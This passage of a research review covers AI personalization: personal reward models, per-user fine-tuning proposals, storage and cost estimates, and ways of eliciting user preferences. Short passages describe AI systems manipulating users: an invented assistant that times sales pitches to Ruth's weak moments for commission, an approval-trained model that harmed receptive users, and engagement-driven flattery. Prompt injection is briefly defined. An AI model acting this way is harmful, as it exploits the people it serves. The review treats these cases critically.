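The researchers also changed some of the methods. PReF compares two complete answers, so they rebuilt it to score one unfinished answer and devised a new way to initialise it. They trained the alternating version of LoRe without the ready-made reward model its developers started from. The experiment may therefore have tested weaker versions of both methods.

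However, the original results are not a reliable standard for comparison either. According to Rezk and colleagues, LoRe's published code does not reproduce its reported PRISM results because of a data preparation fault. The simulated choices added to PRISM for PReF include exactly 50 users for every pair of answers. PReF's starting procedure benefits from this overlap, which the real data lacks.

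Reward-guided decoding may be at fault. It assumes that a reward for whole answers can be divided among single words, and the researchers acknowledge that this is a known source of error. GenARM was designed to remove this problem but did no better, so they suspect a deeper one. They did not test whether the personal rewards would work better for picking among finished answers, as PReF did for its 28 volunteers, so their results don't contradict that study.

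Title-writing is also a weak test of preference, because a paper's content largely determines its title and leaves little room for taste. The comparisons are even less personal, because the rejected title comes from a different paper. A reward model can pick the right title by matching the topic, without knowing anything about the author, which probably explains why the shared model ranked 85% of the pairs correctly. Rewarding a policy for matching the topic does little to improve its titles, because it already has the abstract.

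The same doubt applies to the winning method. Retrieved examples come from the author's most similar papers, so their titles may supply technical terms that the new title needs. Random examples show the model what research titles generally look like. The experiment never put another researcher's titles in the prompt, so it can't show how much of the 3.4-point gain over no tailoring depends on using this particular author's titles.

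### Choosing among finished answers

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, tested the option that Rezk's team had ruled out as too slow. They gave Qwen2.5-7B the user's profile in its prompt and had it write 64 answers to each request. Their nine datasets cover research titles, headlines, tweets, long answers to questions and explanations of why a product suits someone.

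First they picked the answer closest to a reference text for that user, which requires having the reference in advance. Results kept improving as the number of sampled answers rose to 64, so the samples already included well-fitting answers. A good general reward model was poor at picking them out, even with the user's profile in its prompt. On eight of the nine datasets, the best of four such models captured less than 12% of the possible gain, and on research titles it captured 2%. Part of the possible gain is due to chance, though, because one of 64 varied answers will share more words with the reference by luck, and no selector could predict which.

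Ma and his co-authors then trained a ranker with about 3 million parameters. It uses the policy's internal representations of the request, the profile and the answer, so it requires almost no computation beyond generating the 64 answers. They trained it without preference pairs, by scoring each sampled answer on its overlap with the reference text. On every dataset, the ranker picked better answers than all four general reward models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters each.

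Ma and colleagues also used the ranker to guide decoding, so that the policy had to write only one answer. This usually worked about as well as choosing the best of two to four samples, but on headlines the guided text was worse than a single ordinary sample. They agree with Rezk's team that guided decoding captures little of the improvement a reward makes possible. They disagree with Rezk's team about the remedy, because they found larger gains from generating many answers and choosing well among them.

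Those gains depend little on whose preferences the ranker uses. On the product explanations, the team compared the ranker with six methods that learn from each user's own comparisons. It roughly tied with VPL, beat LoRe and PReF, and came second to GPO. The team then gave each user another user's fitted weights or examples. For every trained method, including their own, this changed ROUGE-L (similar to ROUGE-1, but sensitive to word order) by at most 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1. The selectors had learned what a suitable answer looks like in general.

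Ma and his colleagues' explanation is that the profile in the prompt had already tailored all 64 answers, leaving little for a personal reward to improve. Their experiment is the best support for Rezk's advice to begin with the prompt, because it includes the swap between users that the title experiment lacked. However, the comparisons were based on word overlap rather than people's choices, and most users had fewer than ten past reviews. In the three question-answering datasets, the reference answers came from a benchmark and were written by Gemini 3 Flash rather than the users.

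### Whether a better benchmark would predict the writing

That benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench*, which Ma and several colleagues published in April 2026, most directly challenges the claim that ranking scores don't predict writing. In each pair of answers, one meets the user's personal criteria and the other avoids them. The researchers argue that accuracy on these pairs predicts how well a reward model will steer a policy.

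One study ranked six general reward models by accuracy on the benchmark, then used each one to pick the best of 16 answers and, separately, to train a small policy by reinforcement learning. A language model judged the output by the user's criteria. The benchmark ranking correlated with the ranking by output quality at 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training, where 1 is perfect agreement. For two older personalized test sets, the correlations were between 0.03 and 0.14.

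This is an improvement, but a random ordering of only six models would reach 0.26 about one time in three and 0.37 about one time in four. The best model on the benchmark came first in both writing tests, but the worst, which was right only 54% of the time on average, came second in both. None of the six had any information about the user, so the experiment can't show whether a better personal reward would lead to better writing.

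The benchmark's other results support putting preferences into words. Gemini 3 Flash picked the right answer 98% to 99% of the time when given the user's criteria, compared with 72% to 76% without them. The hard part is therefore finding out the criteria rather than applying them. Pasting the user's past questions into the prompts of ready-made reward models made them less accurate. Training a separate model to turn those questions into explicit criteria restored the lost accuracy, and in many cases raised it above what the reward models had achieved with no information about the user.

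## Models trained on one person's own data

Rezk and colleagues ruled out training a separate policy for every user before they began their experiment, but a few startups want to do this with the emails, documents and chats that a person already has. What the model learns about that person would then be stored in its weights and wouldn't have to fit into a prompt. This is the most ambitious form of personalization, and so far little published evidence supports it.

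### Workshop Labs and Garden

Workshop Labs built Garden, which trains a model on a user's own data. The user connects an email account, documents and a calendar, and Garden keeps adding information from later emails and appointments. The company advertises an AI that "thinks just like you", with the user's voice, style and taste. It also presents Garden as protection for workers. It fears that AI will make human expertise worthless, and hopes that a model with one person's expertise will make that person harder to replace.

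A person's sent emails show what the writer knows and how they write. They show much less about the writer's taste, because they don't include the drafts the writer deleted. In preference training terms, the emails are chosen answers with no rejected ones to compare them with. The writer's values are even harder to infer, since people write plenty of polite things they don't mean.

Garden's product page reports no test of fit on choices that the model hasn't seen. Workshop Labs' staff did give figures for training speed. On the forum Hacker News, addiefoote8 described how the team rewrote the training code for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters. Training speed on one server with eight GPUs rose from 125 tokens a second to 6,660. One pass through ten million tokens of a person's text would take 22 hours at the old speed and 25 minutes at the new one. The team held back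 the code to check whether such cheap training would help anyone make biological weapons, though a colleague expected that it would not. Faster training makes a product like Garden more affordable, but the resulting model may still not resemble its user.

### What Thinking Machines has offered since

In 2026 Workshop Labs moved to Thinking Machines Lab. Thinking Machines Lab's training service, Tinker, had been open to everyone since December 2025, according to the company's *Tinker*. Customers write their own training program, and Tinker runs it on the company's GPUs. The program calls four functions, which generate text, compute the direction in which to change the weights, update the weights and save the result. An individual could train a model on their inbox this way, but would have to write the program, choose the examples and decide what counts as a good answer.

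In July 2026 Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters and downloadable weights, so that people could "make it their own" (*Inkling*, 2026). *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lab admits Inkling is not the best model available and built it for firms to fine-tune. A successor, Inkling 2 Small, followed in November. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), Inkling 2 Small fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model by itself in 4 hours and 17 minutes for $426, which included writing the tests, preparing the data and fixing its own mistakes. The 4-billion-parameter model's prediction error on unseen data fell by about 15%.

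Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) lists models that customers have built for financial judgement, hardware design, search, specialised coding, audio analysis and forecasting. None of these is like Garden. It also reports that the demands of large companies have shifted the lab's focus. Those customers can usually measure success. In one example, training on expert demonstrations raised a model's accuracy at using software tools from 42.9% to as much as 70.6%, and a computer can check whether a tool call was right. A prediction of what Ruth would have thought of a film can't be checked this way, because there is no known correct answer.

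Another startup, Engram, wants to put a whole team's knowledge into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, so it too is working for organisations. By contrast, First Person Labs aims to personalise models more than ChatGPT and Claude do by keeping notes, according to Hornstein's *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*.

In a small experiment for *Can ChatGPT Learn My Life* (2025), the author wore a camera almost continuously for a week and fine-tuned a model on automatic summaries of the recordings. The model learned some basic facts about the author's life, but it also got a birthday wrong and invented names for real people. Although one week of one person's life is very little data, such mistakes would matter in a product meant to remember everything.

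### The Guardian Angels proposal

Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) is a far more detailed plan. Gwern wants each person to have a model that emulates their personality, values and preferences, and then does more work than the person could.

Gwern's argument starts from the principal-agent problem, in which a principal, such as a client, relies on an agent, such as a broker, who has interests of their own and often knows more. Gwern thinks chatbots are bad agents because their owners profit from advertising and subscriptions, and eventually from replacing the user. The usual remedies are to supervise the agent or pay it differently. Gwern would instead make the agent as much like the principal as possible, so that few conflicting interests remain. Gwern says this solves the problem only "weakly" and does not solve AI alignment in general.

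The model would begin as one without a fixed chatbot personality, trained on everything the user has written. It would then keep learning through dynamic evaluation, an old technique that updates the weights as new text comes in:

θ ← θ + η ∇ log π_θ(next word | text so far)

where θ stands for the weights and η is the step size. Each word the user writes makes the model a little more likely to write the same in similar circumstances. Mixing in some general text, perhaps 5%, is meant to keep it from forgetting its other skills.

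Plain fine-tuning has a weakness that may also explain the invented names. Gwern argues that a model tends to memorise a fact only in the form in which it saw it, and falls back on whatever is typical when a question approaches the fact differently. A model trained on Ruth's note about the drum machine might reproduce the note and still plan a garden tour for her birthday. So the system would first write paraphrases, questions and comments about her messages ("the noise came from her own drum machine") and train on those as well. This helps only if the comments are right. Ruth can't remove a wrong guess from the weights by deleting a line, as she could in a memory file.

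Gwern also suggests training several copies of the model, asking the user about cases where the copies' predictions disagree, and training on the answers so that the same questions need not come up again. Classical results support this approach. If a copy trained only on recordings makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, its total mistakes over T steps can grow like εT², because a mistake leads to situations that no recording covers. If the person corrects the copy in the situations it reaches, the total can grow like εT instead. For ε = 1% and T = 100, εT² is 100 mistakes, which guarantees nothing over 100 steps, while εT is one mistake.

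A "mistake" in these results is a disagreement with the person. The results don't guarantee that the person was right or could always answer in time.

Gwern is trying the idea on Gwern's own data, which includes about a gigabyte of text and more than a million chat messages within it, making Gwern the most favourable subject available. The essay describes the prototype but reports no results. The target is a hundredfold increase in output, from less than one good essay a month to as many as three a day. At three a day, Gwern would have about 160 minutes to read and check each essay, so even the finished system would require a lot of the user's time for judging.

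### Whether knowing the user is enough

River AI makes the simpler claim that knowing its user well makes an AI aligned. This is partly right, because many of the failures in earlier sections came from ignorance. An assistant trying to give Ruth a good birthday can't do that if it has never noticed the techno. But knowing the user helps a system pursue whatever goal it already has, even one that doesn't serve the user.

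As an invented example, suppose Ruth's assistant earns its owner a $50 commission whenever she buys music equipment, while honest advice is worth $3 to the owner because satisfied users stay. A generic sales pitch works on Ruth 2% of the time, earning $1 on average, so honest advice is better for the owner. Then the assistant learns that she is tempted late at night, after a good session with the drum machine, and that a pitch at that moment works 20% of the time. The pitch now earns $10 on average, so an assistant that maximises its owner's income stops being honest, even though its goal is the same and it has only learned more about Ruth.

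Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) describes this pressure in existing products. Systems built to maximise engagement learn what reliably gets a reaction from a person, which may do nothing for that person's longer-term projects. Gwern similarly writes that a chatbot can understand without caring. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on user approval is an even clearer counterexample, since it harmed only the users it had learned to recognise as receptive.

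The claim also doesn't account for other people. The personalization tax measured by Dong and colleagues shows that a model that fits a person better doesn't necessarily behave safely.

Sosebee (2026), in *Personal-Values Alignment Tech*, wants much the same thing as River AI but is more careful. He considers aligning an AI with one person's values largely unsolved, and quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says the hardest part is designing an agent that is aligned with its user and producing evidence that it is. Testing what a model knows about its user would not provide enough evidence, because alignment takes more than knowledge.

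This objection applies only partly to *Guardian Angels*. Its model is trained to predict what the user would say or do, not to earn a commission, so the remaining difficulty lies with the user.

### What a faithful copy also copies

Gwern tells of a great-aunt who received so many scam calls that she stopped trusting herself on the phone and had her daughter screen them. Gwern uses the story to show why people will need a guardian, but it also shows a problem with emulation. The daughter was useful because she was a different person, and a faithful copy of the great-aunt would fall for the same calls.

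The essay's answer is that the copy should think longer and search more widely than the user would, and so produce a better version of what the user would have produced. This is plausible for careless or hasty mistakes. Someone who overlooks a suspicious address when tired would agree, on reflection, that it was suspicious. It is much less plausible for settled errors, such as a false belief about vaccines, because more thinking from the same premises may only produce better arguments for the error. To correct settled errors, the model needs a standard other than the user's opinion, and then it is no longer just an emulation of the user.

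A model that imitates a person can also keep them from changing. Gârbacea warns that a system which satisfies people's current preferences too well removes the friction that leads them to revise those preferences. Gwern wants the user to keep developing and makes this one of three core principles. But a model trained on twenty years of someone's writing has far more evidence of what they were like in the past than of how they are changing now, and continual training corrects this slowly unless recent text gets extra weight.

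A model that emulates one person might resist some attacks, but it also creates a new security risk. Gwern speculates that a model with a fixed identity would resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or a web page. On this view, an ordinary assistant will follow instructions from anyone, whereas a model that emulates Ruth would refuse to send her passwords to a stranger. Nobody has shown this, and people with firm identities do fall for phishing. A thief who copied the model would have Ruth's secrets and writing style, and could use it to test which lies she would believe.

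Gwern and Gârbacea disagree most sharply about how a personalized model should treat people other than its user. Gwern holds that a guardian angel (GA) must be free to be as rude or heretical as its user, and that "the principal's ethics are not the GA-developer's problem". If Ruth wants to frighten her neighbour into moving out, a perfect emulation of her would write the letter better than she could. Gârbacea would let tone, length and technical level vary freely, but keep factual accuracy and protection against harm to third parties the same for all users. Her position is better for any output that reaches other people. The more closely a model matches its principal, the less reason the principal-agent argument gives to protect the neighbour, who is not the principal. The potential harm is greater in the uses Gwern has in mind, which include political participation and military oversight.

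### Storage is the cheap part

The usual way to give each user separate weights is a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Many of a language model's weights form square tables. If such a table W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. The adapter leaves W alone and adds a correction made of two thin tables:

y = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x is the input, y is the output, A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, where 8 is the adapter's rank. Together, A and B hold 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. Adapters on two tables in each of 32 layers have 64 × 65,536, or about 4.2 million, weights in total. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, these take up 8.4 megabytes per user.

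| What the provider stores | Per user | For a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Ten 4-byte numbers, as in reward factorization | 40 bytes | 40 gigabytes |
| A rank-8 adapter | 8.4 megabytes | 8.4 petabytes |
| A gigabyte of the user's text, for retraining | 1 gigabyte | 1 exabyte |
| A full copy of an 8-billion-parameter model | 16 gigabytes | 16 exabytes |

The adapters need about 210,000 times as much space as the ten numbers, but a company with a billion users can afford to store them. They total 8.4 petabytes, which would fit on 420 hard disks of 20 terabytes each, before backups. A gigabyte of one person's original text would take more than a hundred times as much space as their adapter, although few people have that much text.

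Ten numbers may be nearly enough to represent a person's taste. Gwern guesses that the main differences in personality and moral values amount to kilobits per person, and ten 4-byte numbers hold 320 bits. The adapter holds 67 million bits, so the extra capacity would go mostly to knowledge and style. The adapter may still be too small for a lifetime of text. Gwern expects adapters to match full fine-tuning at first and then fall behind as a user's data grows to billions of tokens.

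### Training, serving and privacy

At Workshop Labs' speed, training an adapter for each of a billion users, with one pass through ten million tokens per user, would occupy about 48,000 eight-GPU servers for a year. That estimate is for a trillion-parameter model, and a small one would need far less. The training must be repeated whenever the provider replaces the model, because an adapter works only with the weights it was trained with. ChatGPT dropped GPT-5.1 after four months, and a provider that replaced its models at that pace would have to retrain every user's adapter three times a year. This is why Gwern's design keeps a permanent log of the user's data.

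When users share the weights W, a server can handle many of their requests together by loading W once and applying it to all of them. This still works with adapters, since only the small correction B(Ax) differs between users, and a thousand of the adapters above take up 8.4 gigabytes of memory. With full fine-tuning, users no longer share W, so each needs a separate copy of the whole model. At 16 bits, each copy of a model with 100 billion parameters, the upper limit for Gwern's prototype, takes up 200 gigabytes.

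Dynamic evaluation, in which a model learns while answering, at least triples the cost, because computing an update takes about twice as much compute as producing the text. Gwern estimates that an ensemble of three models would cost more than six times as much as one frozen model, though tripling the cost of each model gives nine times. He advises designers to aim for a system that costs over $1,000 a month per user. At that price, serving a billion users would cost $12 trillion a year, so the plan is for executives and researchers first. Gwern expects prices to fall, citing an estimate that algorithms became about three times as efficient each year in 2024 and 2025. At that rate, $1,000 would fall to $37 in three years, but frozen models would get cheaper too, so the cost ratio would stay the same.

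Privacy is the drawback that engineering reduces least. Gârbacea points out that a system can infer politics, health or sexual orientation from preferences that look harmless. Other people also wrote about half of what is in Ruth's inbox, and they never agreed to train her model. If one of them asks her to delete a message, she can remove it from the log, but she has to retrain the model to be sure the message is gone from the weights. Thinking Machines promises that customers own their data and that it never trains on it, but a promise that limits the company's own use doesn't prevent theft. Gwern doubts that ordinary cloud services can be private enough under American law, and thinks home computers are too easy to steal and too tedious to maintain. Gwern therefore chooses tamper-proof servers with encrypted connections, which are one reason for the price.

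### Is it feasible for everyone?

In a June 2026 position paper, Gârbacea responds to the objection that per-user models would need orders of magnitude more resources, which she calls "valid but overstated". Her best evidence is S-LoRA, a system that serves thousands of adapters at once on a single GPU. She grants that memory bandwidth and users without a history remain problems, but regards them as engineering work. She answers the objection that nobody can collect enough data by arguing that a model can learn to adapt from a few examples and choose its questions well.

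Rezk and colleagues prefer reward-guided decoding to per-user training because they consider it less resource-intensive, and Liu and colleagues worry about the resources needed for a separate module for every user. Some researchers doubt that it is practical to store even an adapter for each user.

The two sides partly have different kinds of training in mind. Rezk's team means reinforcement learning against a personal reward. Fitting an adapter to existing text takes less compute, because the system doesn't have to generate and score new answers. For this second kind of training, Gârbacea is right about storage and serving, as the arithmetic above shows. The critics have the better case on data. Most people don't have a gigabyte of prose, and it's hard to tell from the text they do have what they would reject. Gârbacea's reply that a few examples suffice is reasonable, but it weakens the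 case for separate weights, because a few examples also fit in a prompt. Tang and colleagues found larger models "quite good at personalization with prompting" and used them only to generate data for their experiments on small ones.

Whether an adapter beats a prompt for the same person with the same data matters more than whether a provider can afford a billion adapters. A fair trial would train adapters for a hundred people, hold out their later choices, and use those choices to compare each adapter with the same model given the same documents in its prompt. It would also swap adapters between users, as Ma and colleagues did with their personal rewards, to see whether anyone is worse off with a stranger's. With ten million tokens per person, Workshop Labs' code could train all hundred adapters on one server in about 42 hours.

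## Asking users and letting them judge

An adapter trained on everything Ruth has written would still not capture preferences she has never expressed. Only she can supply those, which suggests that the further personalisation goes beyond tone and layout, the more of the judging it has to leave to the user. Picking a preset takes one decision, but a model that plans birthdays or answers letters for someone keeps encountering cases that no earlier decision covers.

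A system can leave the judgement to users by letting them describe what they want, answer questions, rate results, or set limits on what the system may do. These methods take different amounts of effort, and some work much better than others.

### Describing a preference or showing it

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared written instructions with past choices. Each of their 267 American participants made 13 choices between two lotteries, for example between a sure sum and a gamble for a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, and made 13 similar choices themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74% of these new choices from the earlier ones and 71% from the written instructions. Two earlier choices were enough to match the accuracy of the instructions.

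When an AI model wrote the instructions instead of the participants, predictions became about as accurate as those based on choices. So written instructions can convey preferences well, but people find them hard to write. People are also poor judges of how well they write them. About half the participants communicated better through choices and a quarter through writing, but when they had to pick which agent would play for them, they did not pick the better one significantly more often than chance.

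The three-point gap is small, and preferences about lotteries are unusually easy to show through choices. Lotteries differ only in their payouts and probabilities, so just two choices can reveal a dislike of risk.

### Letting the model ask

An assistant can also think up the cases itself. Decision theorists and designers of recommender systems had long studied which questions to ask people. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the questions and adapt them to each answer. They recruited 388 people for three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 spent five minutes with some participants, asking yes-or-no questions, asking open questions or inventing borderline cases. Others wrote a description of their preferences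 or labelled ready-made examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases.

Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions in all three tasks, though in the moral task the sample was too small to rule out chance. Across all the questioning methods, questions led to better predictions in six of ten comparisons. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

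One participant's answers show how people can leave out exceptions when they write down their preferences. They wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, and later accepted one ending in .edu. They recognised the exception as soon as they saw it but had not thought of it while writing the rule.

### When one question is worth asking

GPT-4 had five minutes to fill in that experiment, whereas an everyday assistant has to decide whether to interrupt at all. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a rule that decision theorists worked out in the 1960s. The value of a question is

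Σ P(y) · max U(a | y) − max U(a)

Here y is a possible answer, P(y) is its probability, a is an action, and U is how well that action is expected to serve the user. The first term is the expected result if the assistant asks and then picks the best action for each answer. The second is the result of acting now. The assistant asks only if the difference exceeds c, which accounts for the user's time and effort.

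In the example of Ruth's birthday, suppose a plan that suits her is worth 10 points, a plan that doesn't is worth nothing, and asking a question loses 1 point. If the assistant has noticed one of her three hints, it estimates a 17% chance that she would prefer the club. Booking the garden tour is then worth 8.3 points on average. Asking first guarantees the right plan, which is worth 10. The assistant should ask, because the 1.7 points it gains from a better plan are more than the 1 point it loses by asking.

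| Hints noticed | Chance that she prefers the club | Plan without asking | Value of the question | Ask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | Garden tour | 0.2 | No |
| One | 17% | Garden tour | 1.7 | Yes |
| Two | 67% | Club | 3.3 | Yes |
| Three | 95% | Club | 0.5 | No |

Whether to ask depends as much on the stakes as on the degree of doubt. If Ruth only wanted background music for an evening, worth 1 point, asking would not be justified in any row of the table.

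The first row casts doubt on whether asking can help people whom an assistant has stereotyped. An assistant that has missed all the hints is confident about the garden tour, so it doesn't ask. The rule relies on the assistant's own estimate of its uncertainty, which is least reliable for people like Ruth.

Unreliable answers also make questions less valuable. Suppose Ruth's answer reflects what she would enjoy only four times in five. With one hint noticed, the answer "club" would raise the probability from 17% to 45%, and the tour would still be the better choice. Neither answer would change the plan, so the question would be worthless. With two hints, the question would be worth 1.3 points.

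Dong and his co-authors had language models estimate these probabilities and tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty per question. The alternatives included rules that ask whenever confidence falls below a hand-tuned threshold.

### Questions that pay off later

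A question that isn't worth asking today may be worth asking once for the whole year. If Ruth's taste in nights out matters for eight outings, the 0.2 points in the first row become 1.6, which is more than the question costs. The October 2026 paper *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) builds this into agents that book, shop and schedule for the same person. The value of learning a preference m is

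E[Σ ΔU(task; m)] − λ · effort − β · disclosure risk

where ΔU is the improvement that m brings to each later task, and E is the average over the tasks that may come. Effort counts even if the user refuses to answer. Disclosure risk counts only if they reveal something, and is higher for sensitive facts. The weights λ and β set how much each matters.

The researchers tested this on 180 simulated users with 27 preferences each, about half of which were hidden at the start. Each user had ten tasks, each worth up to 1 point.

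| When the agent asks | Questions per user | Total task score | After subtracting effort and risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 6.29 | 6.29 |
| About everything it may ask | 13.5 | 7.26 | 4.92 |
| About whatever a language model considers most worth knowing | 11.3 | 7.08 | 5.63 |
| When the current task justifies it | 2.0 | 6.85 | 6.66 |
| When later tasks justify it | 3.7 | 7.11 | 6.76 |
| With perfect foresight | 2.1 | 7.27 | 7.06 |

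Asking about everything produced better bookings than never asking, but left the user worse off overall. When Wang and colleagues removed the effort term from their method, it asked 1.79 times as many questions, and the share that were useless for the ten tasks rose from 39% to 56%. The task score rose by only 0.07, and the net score fell by 0.26.

These net scores depend on the penalty for user effort, which the researchers chose. If the penalty were less than about a third as large, asking about everything would score higher than never asking. No real person took part, so the experiment cannot show how much a question burdens someone who is busy or has already answered four.

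Looking ahead also gave only a modest advantage. Over ten tasks, its lead over asking only when the current task justifies the question could be due to chance. The lead was clear over 20 tasks among the 120 users who had at least one preference worth asking about only if it is used repeatedly. The method learned 80% of those preferences, while the simpler rule learned 5%. But the agent with perfect foresight learned only 45% of them and achieved a higher net score, so the method still asks too many questions.

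### What strangers can judge

Rating is easier than describing, and a company can pay other people to do it. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, examine how well this works. They took conversations from 47 users of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, and hired three fluent English speakers through the recruitment site Prolific to judge three stages of personalisation.

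In the first stage, Llama-3.3-70B extracted facts about each user, and the annotators judged whether the conversations supported those facts. Problems were 22 percentage points more common with real conversations than with synthetic ones. More than half of the doubtful cases were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone is learning French.

In the second stage, the annotators decided which facts should affect the answer to a new question. They marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while five language models marked 40% to 60%. Before extra training, one small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a question about the difference between a mode and a scale in music.

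Cohen's κ, the measure of agreement used here, is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The annotators averaged 0.31 with each other on the first stage and 0.43 on the second. On the second stage, the models averaged 0.60 with each other but only 0.30 with the annotators. Agreement among models therefore doesn't indicate that people would agree with them.

In the third stage, annotators compared a personalised answer with a generic one on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. They rated 54.6% of the personalised answers no better than the generic ones. The researchers then had the five models rate the same pairs.

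| Judge | Average rating | Rank correlation with the annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.18 | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4.02 | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.43 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.52 | 0.31 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.49 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 3.41 | 0.11 |

Reward models trained on the annotators' ratings reached about 0.3.

### What a rank correlation of 0.3 means

Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the same items:

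ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two positions. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders average 0, and opposite orders give −1. Suppose people rank five answers from first to fifth, and a model puts those same answers third, first, fifth, second and fourth. The squared differences add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. The model has put six of the ten possible pairs in the same order as people, when guessing would get five.

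Only the order counts, which is why Llama can have the highest correlation in the table while also overrating personalised answers the most.

One reason for the low figures is that the annotators disagreed with one another. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.33. At that level, one annotator would correlate at roughly 0.40 with the average of the other two, so the best models predicted the annotators almost as well as another annotator would. But a model that perfectly captured what the three had in common could have reached about 0.77 with their average, so the models also missed a good deal of what the annotators shared. The trained reward models were small, with at most about 1.5 billion parameters. They also had little to learn from, since the annotators rated only 80 pairs of answers, each against a few facts about the user.

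But even a correlation of 1 would show only that a model agreed with three annotators who didn't know the user. The WildChat users never saw the answers, and they hadn't asked the questions, which Zhang and colleagues took from another dataset. The annotators had to imagine what someone would want based on a line such as "the user is a Java developer". If they read that Ruth is a retired church organist, all three might give the garden tour full marks. The researchers acknowledge that the person an answer is meant for should ideally judge it.

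### People judging answers about themselves

In October 2026, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* published about 1,000 judgements from 87 people on answers to their own past ChatGPT questions. Each person also supplied a profile drawn from their chats and recent experiences. For each question, one model wrote two answers, one with nine of the person's memories in the prompt and one without. The instructions for using the memories varied.

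| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | About the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use them where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use them whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

So the strangers were right overall that personalised answers are often no improvement. The percentages don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions where memories changed the answer substantially. AI judges again overrated personalisation. Among pairs with a clear preference, people chose the answer with memories 45% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-5.2 and 81% for an off-the-shelf reward model.

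The same study contains the best evidence against the claim that each user must do the judging. The researchers trained a simple model on some participants' choices and tested it on others. It predicted 72.8% of the second group's clear preferences, while GPT-5.2 predicted 58.1%. Some of what it learned concerned memory, for example that people dislike answers that assume more about them than the evidence supports. However, the two features with the most weight were the number of headings and the length of the answer. Other people's judgements can evidently teach a system when to leave a memory out, but they are less likely to reveal what a particular person wants.

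### Who should set the limits

Learning what a person wants from their descriptions, answers and ratings doesn't settle what a system should be allowed to do with that information. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, pair each benefit of personalisation with a related risk. A model that adapts to someone's values may also reinforce their biases, and one that provides companionship may encourage unhealthy attachment. For society, personalisation could improve the representation of minority views but also increase polarisation.

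Kirk and her co-authors list the effort of giving feedback as a risk of personalization and describe it as unpaid work that benefits the company. This work may fall hardest on people whom the default serves worst, because they have the most to correct. A system could spare them by inferring preferences from behaviour, but the researchers expect that to increase profiling and invasions of privacy.

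They propose three layers of limits. No layer may permit what a higher one forbids.

| Who sets the limit | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lawmakers | Illegal content | No personalisation towards incitement to genocide or child abuse material |
| The company or developer community | Legal but harmful or disputed behaviour | One developer allows "anti-woke" jokes, another allows only centrist politics |
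| The user | Everything that remains | Reading level, style, what the model remembers |

Unlike Gwern's proposal, this arrangement lets a company forbid threatening letters to neighbours, even if Ruth wants one. Users can also make some choices within the middle layer. For example, Anthropic keeps religion and health out of Claude's memory by default but lets users change that.

This approach is weakest against flattery. The law allows a model to tell Ruth that she was right to shout at her neighbour, and she may enjoy hearing it, so the company has to set the limit. Kirk and colleagues list profit among the motives that shape such limits, and a company that trains on users' approval has a reason to set a loose one. Outside tests for sycophancy would help more than giving users another setting.

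### Preferences that form while people choose

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) dispute the assumption, implicit in the methods above, that users already know what they are being asked about. On their view, every question also influences the user's preferences. They review decades of research in which people form their preferences while choosing. Patients judge a treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. People express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. After a choice, they often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, especially if they had no strong preference beforehand.

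If that is right, a system that perfectly predicts what users want could take away their chance to work it out for themselves. Ruth may not know whether she wants to forgive her neighbour until she has thought about it, and an assistant that drafts the letter it expects her to want would decide for her.

*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) describes a system built on this idea. Participants watched a simulated farm worker pick apples near other workers' orchards and explained whether it behaved respectfully. A language model then guessed which features they were using and suggested others they might consider. Participants could then revise their view. A second group did the same for a self-driving car in moral dilemmas. With this dialogue in its prompt, the model predicted people's later judgements 9% to 12% more accurately than a version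 without the reflective part.

That gain is useful, though it comes from only 30 participants at one university. Because they labelled the 50 test scenarios after the dialogue, the dialogue may have either drawn out views they already held or given them a rule that they then followed when labelling.

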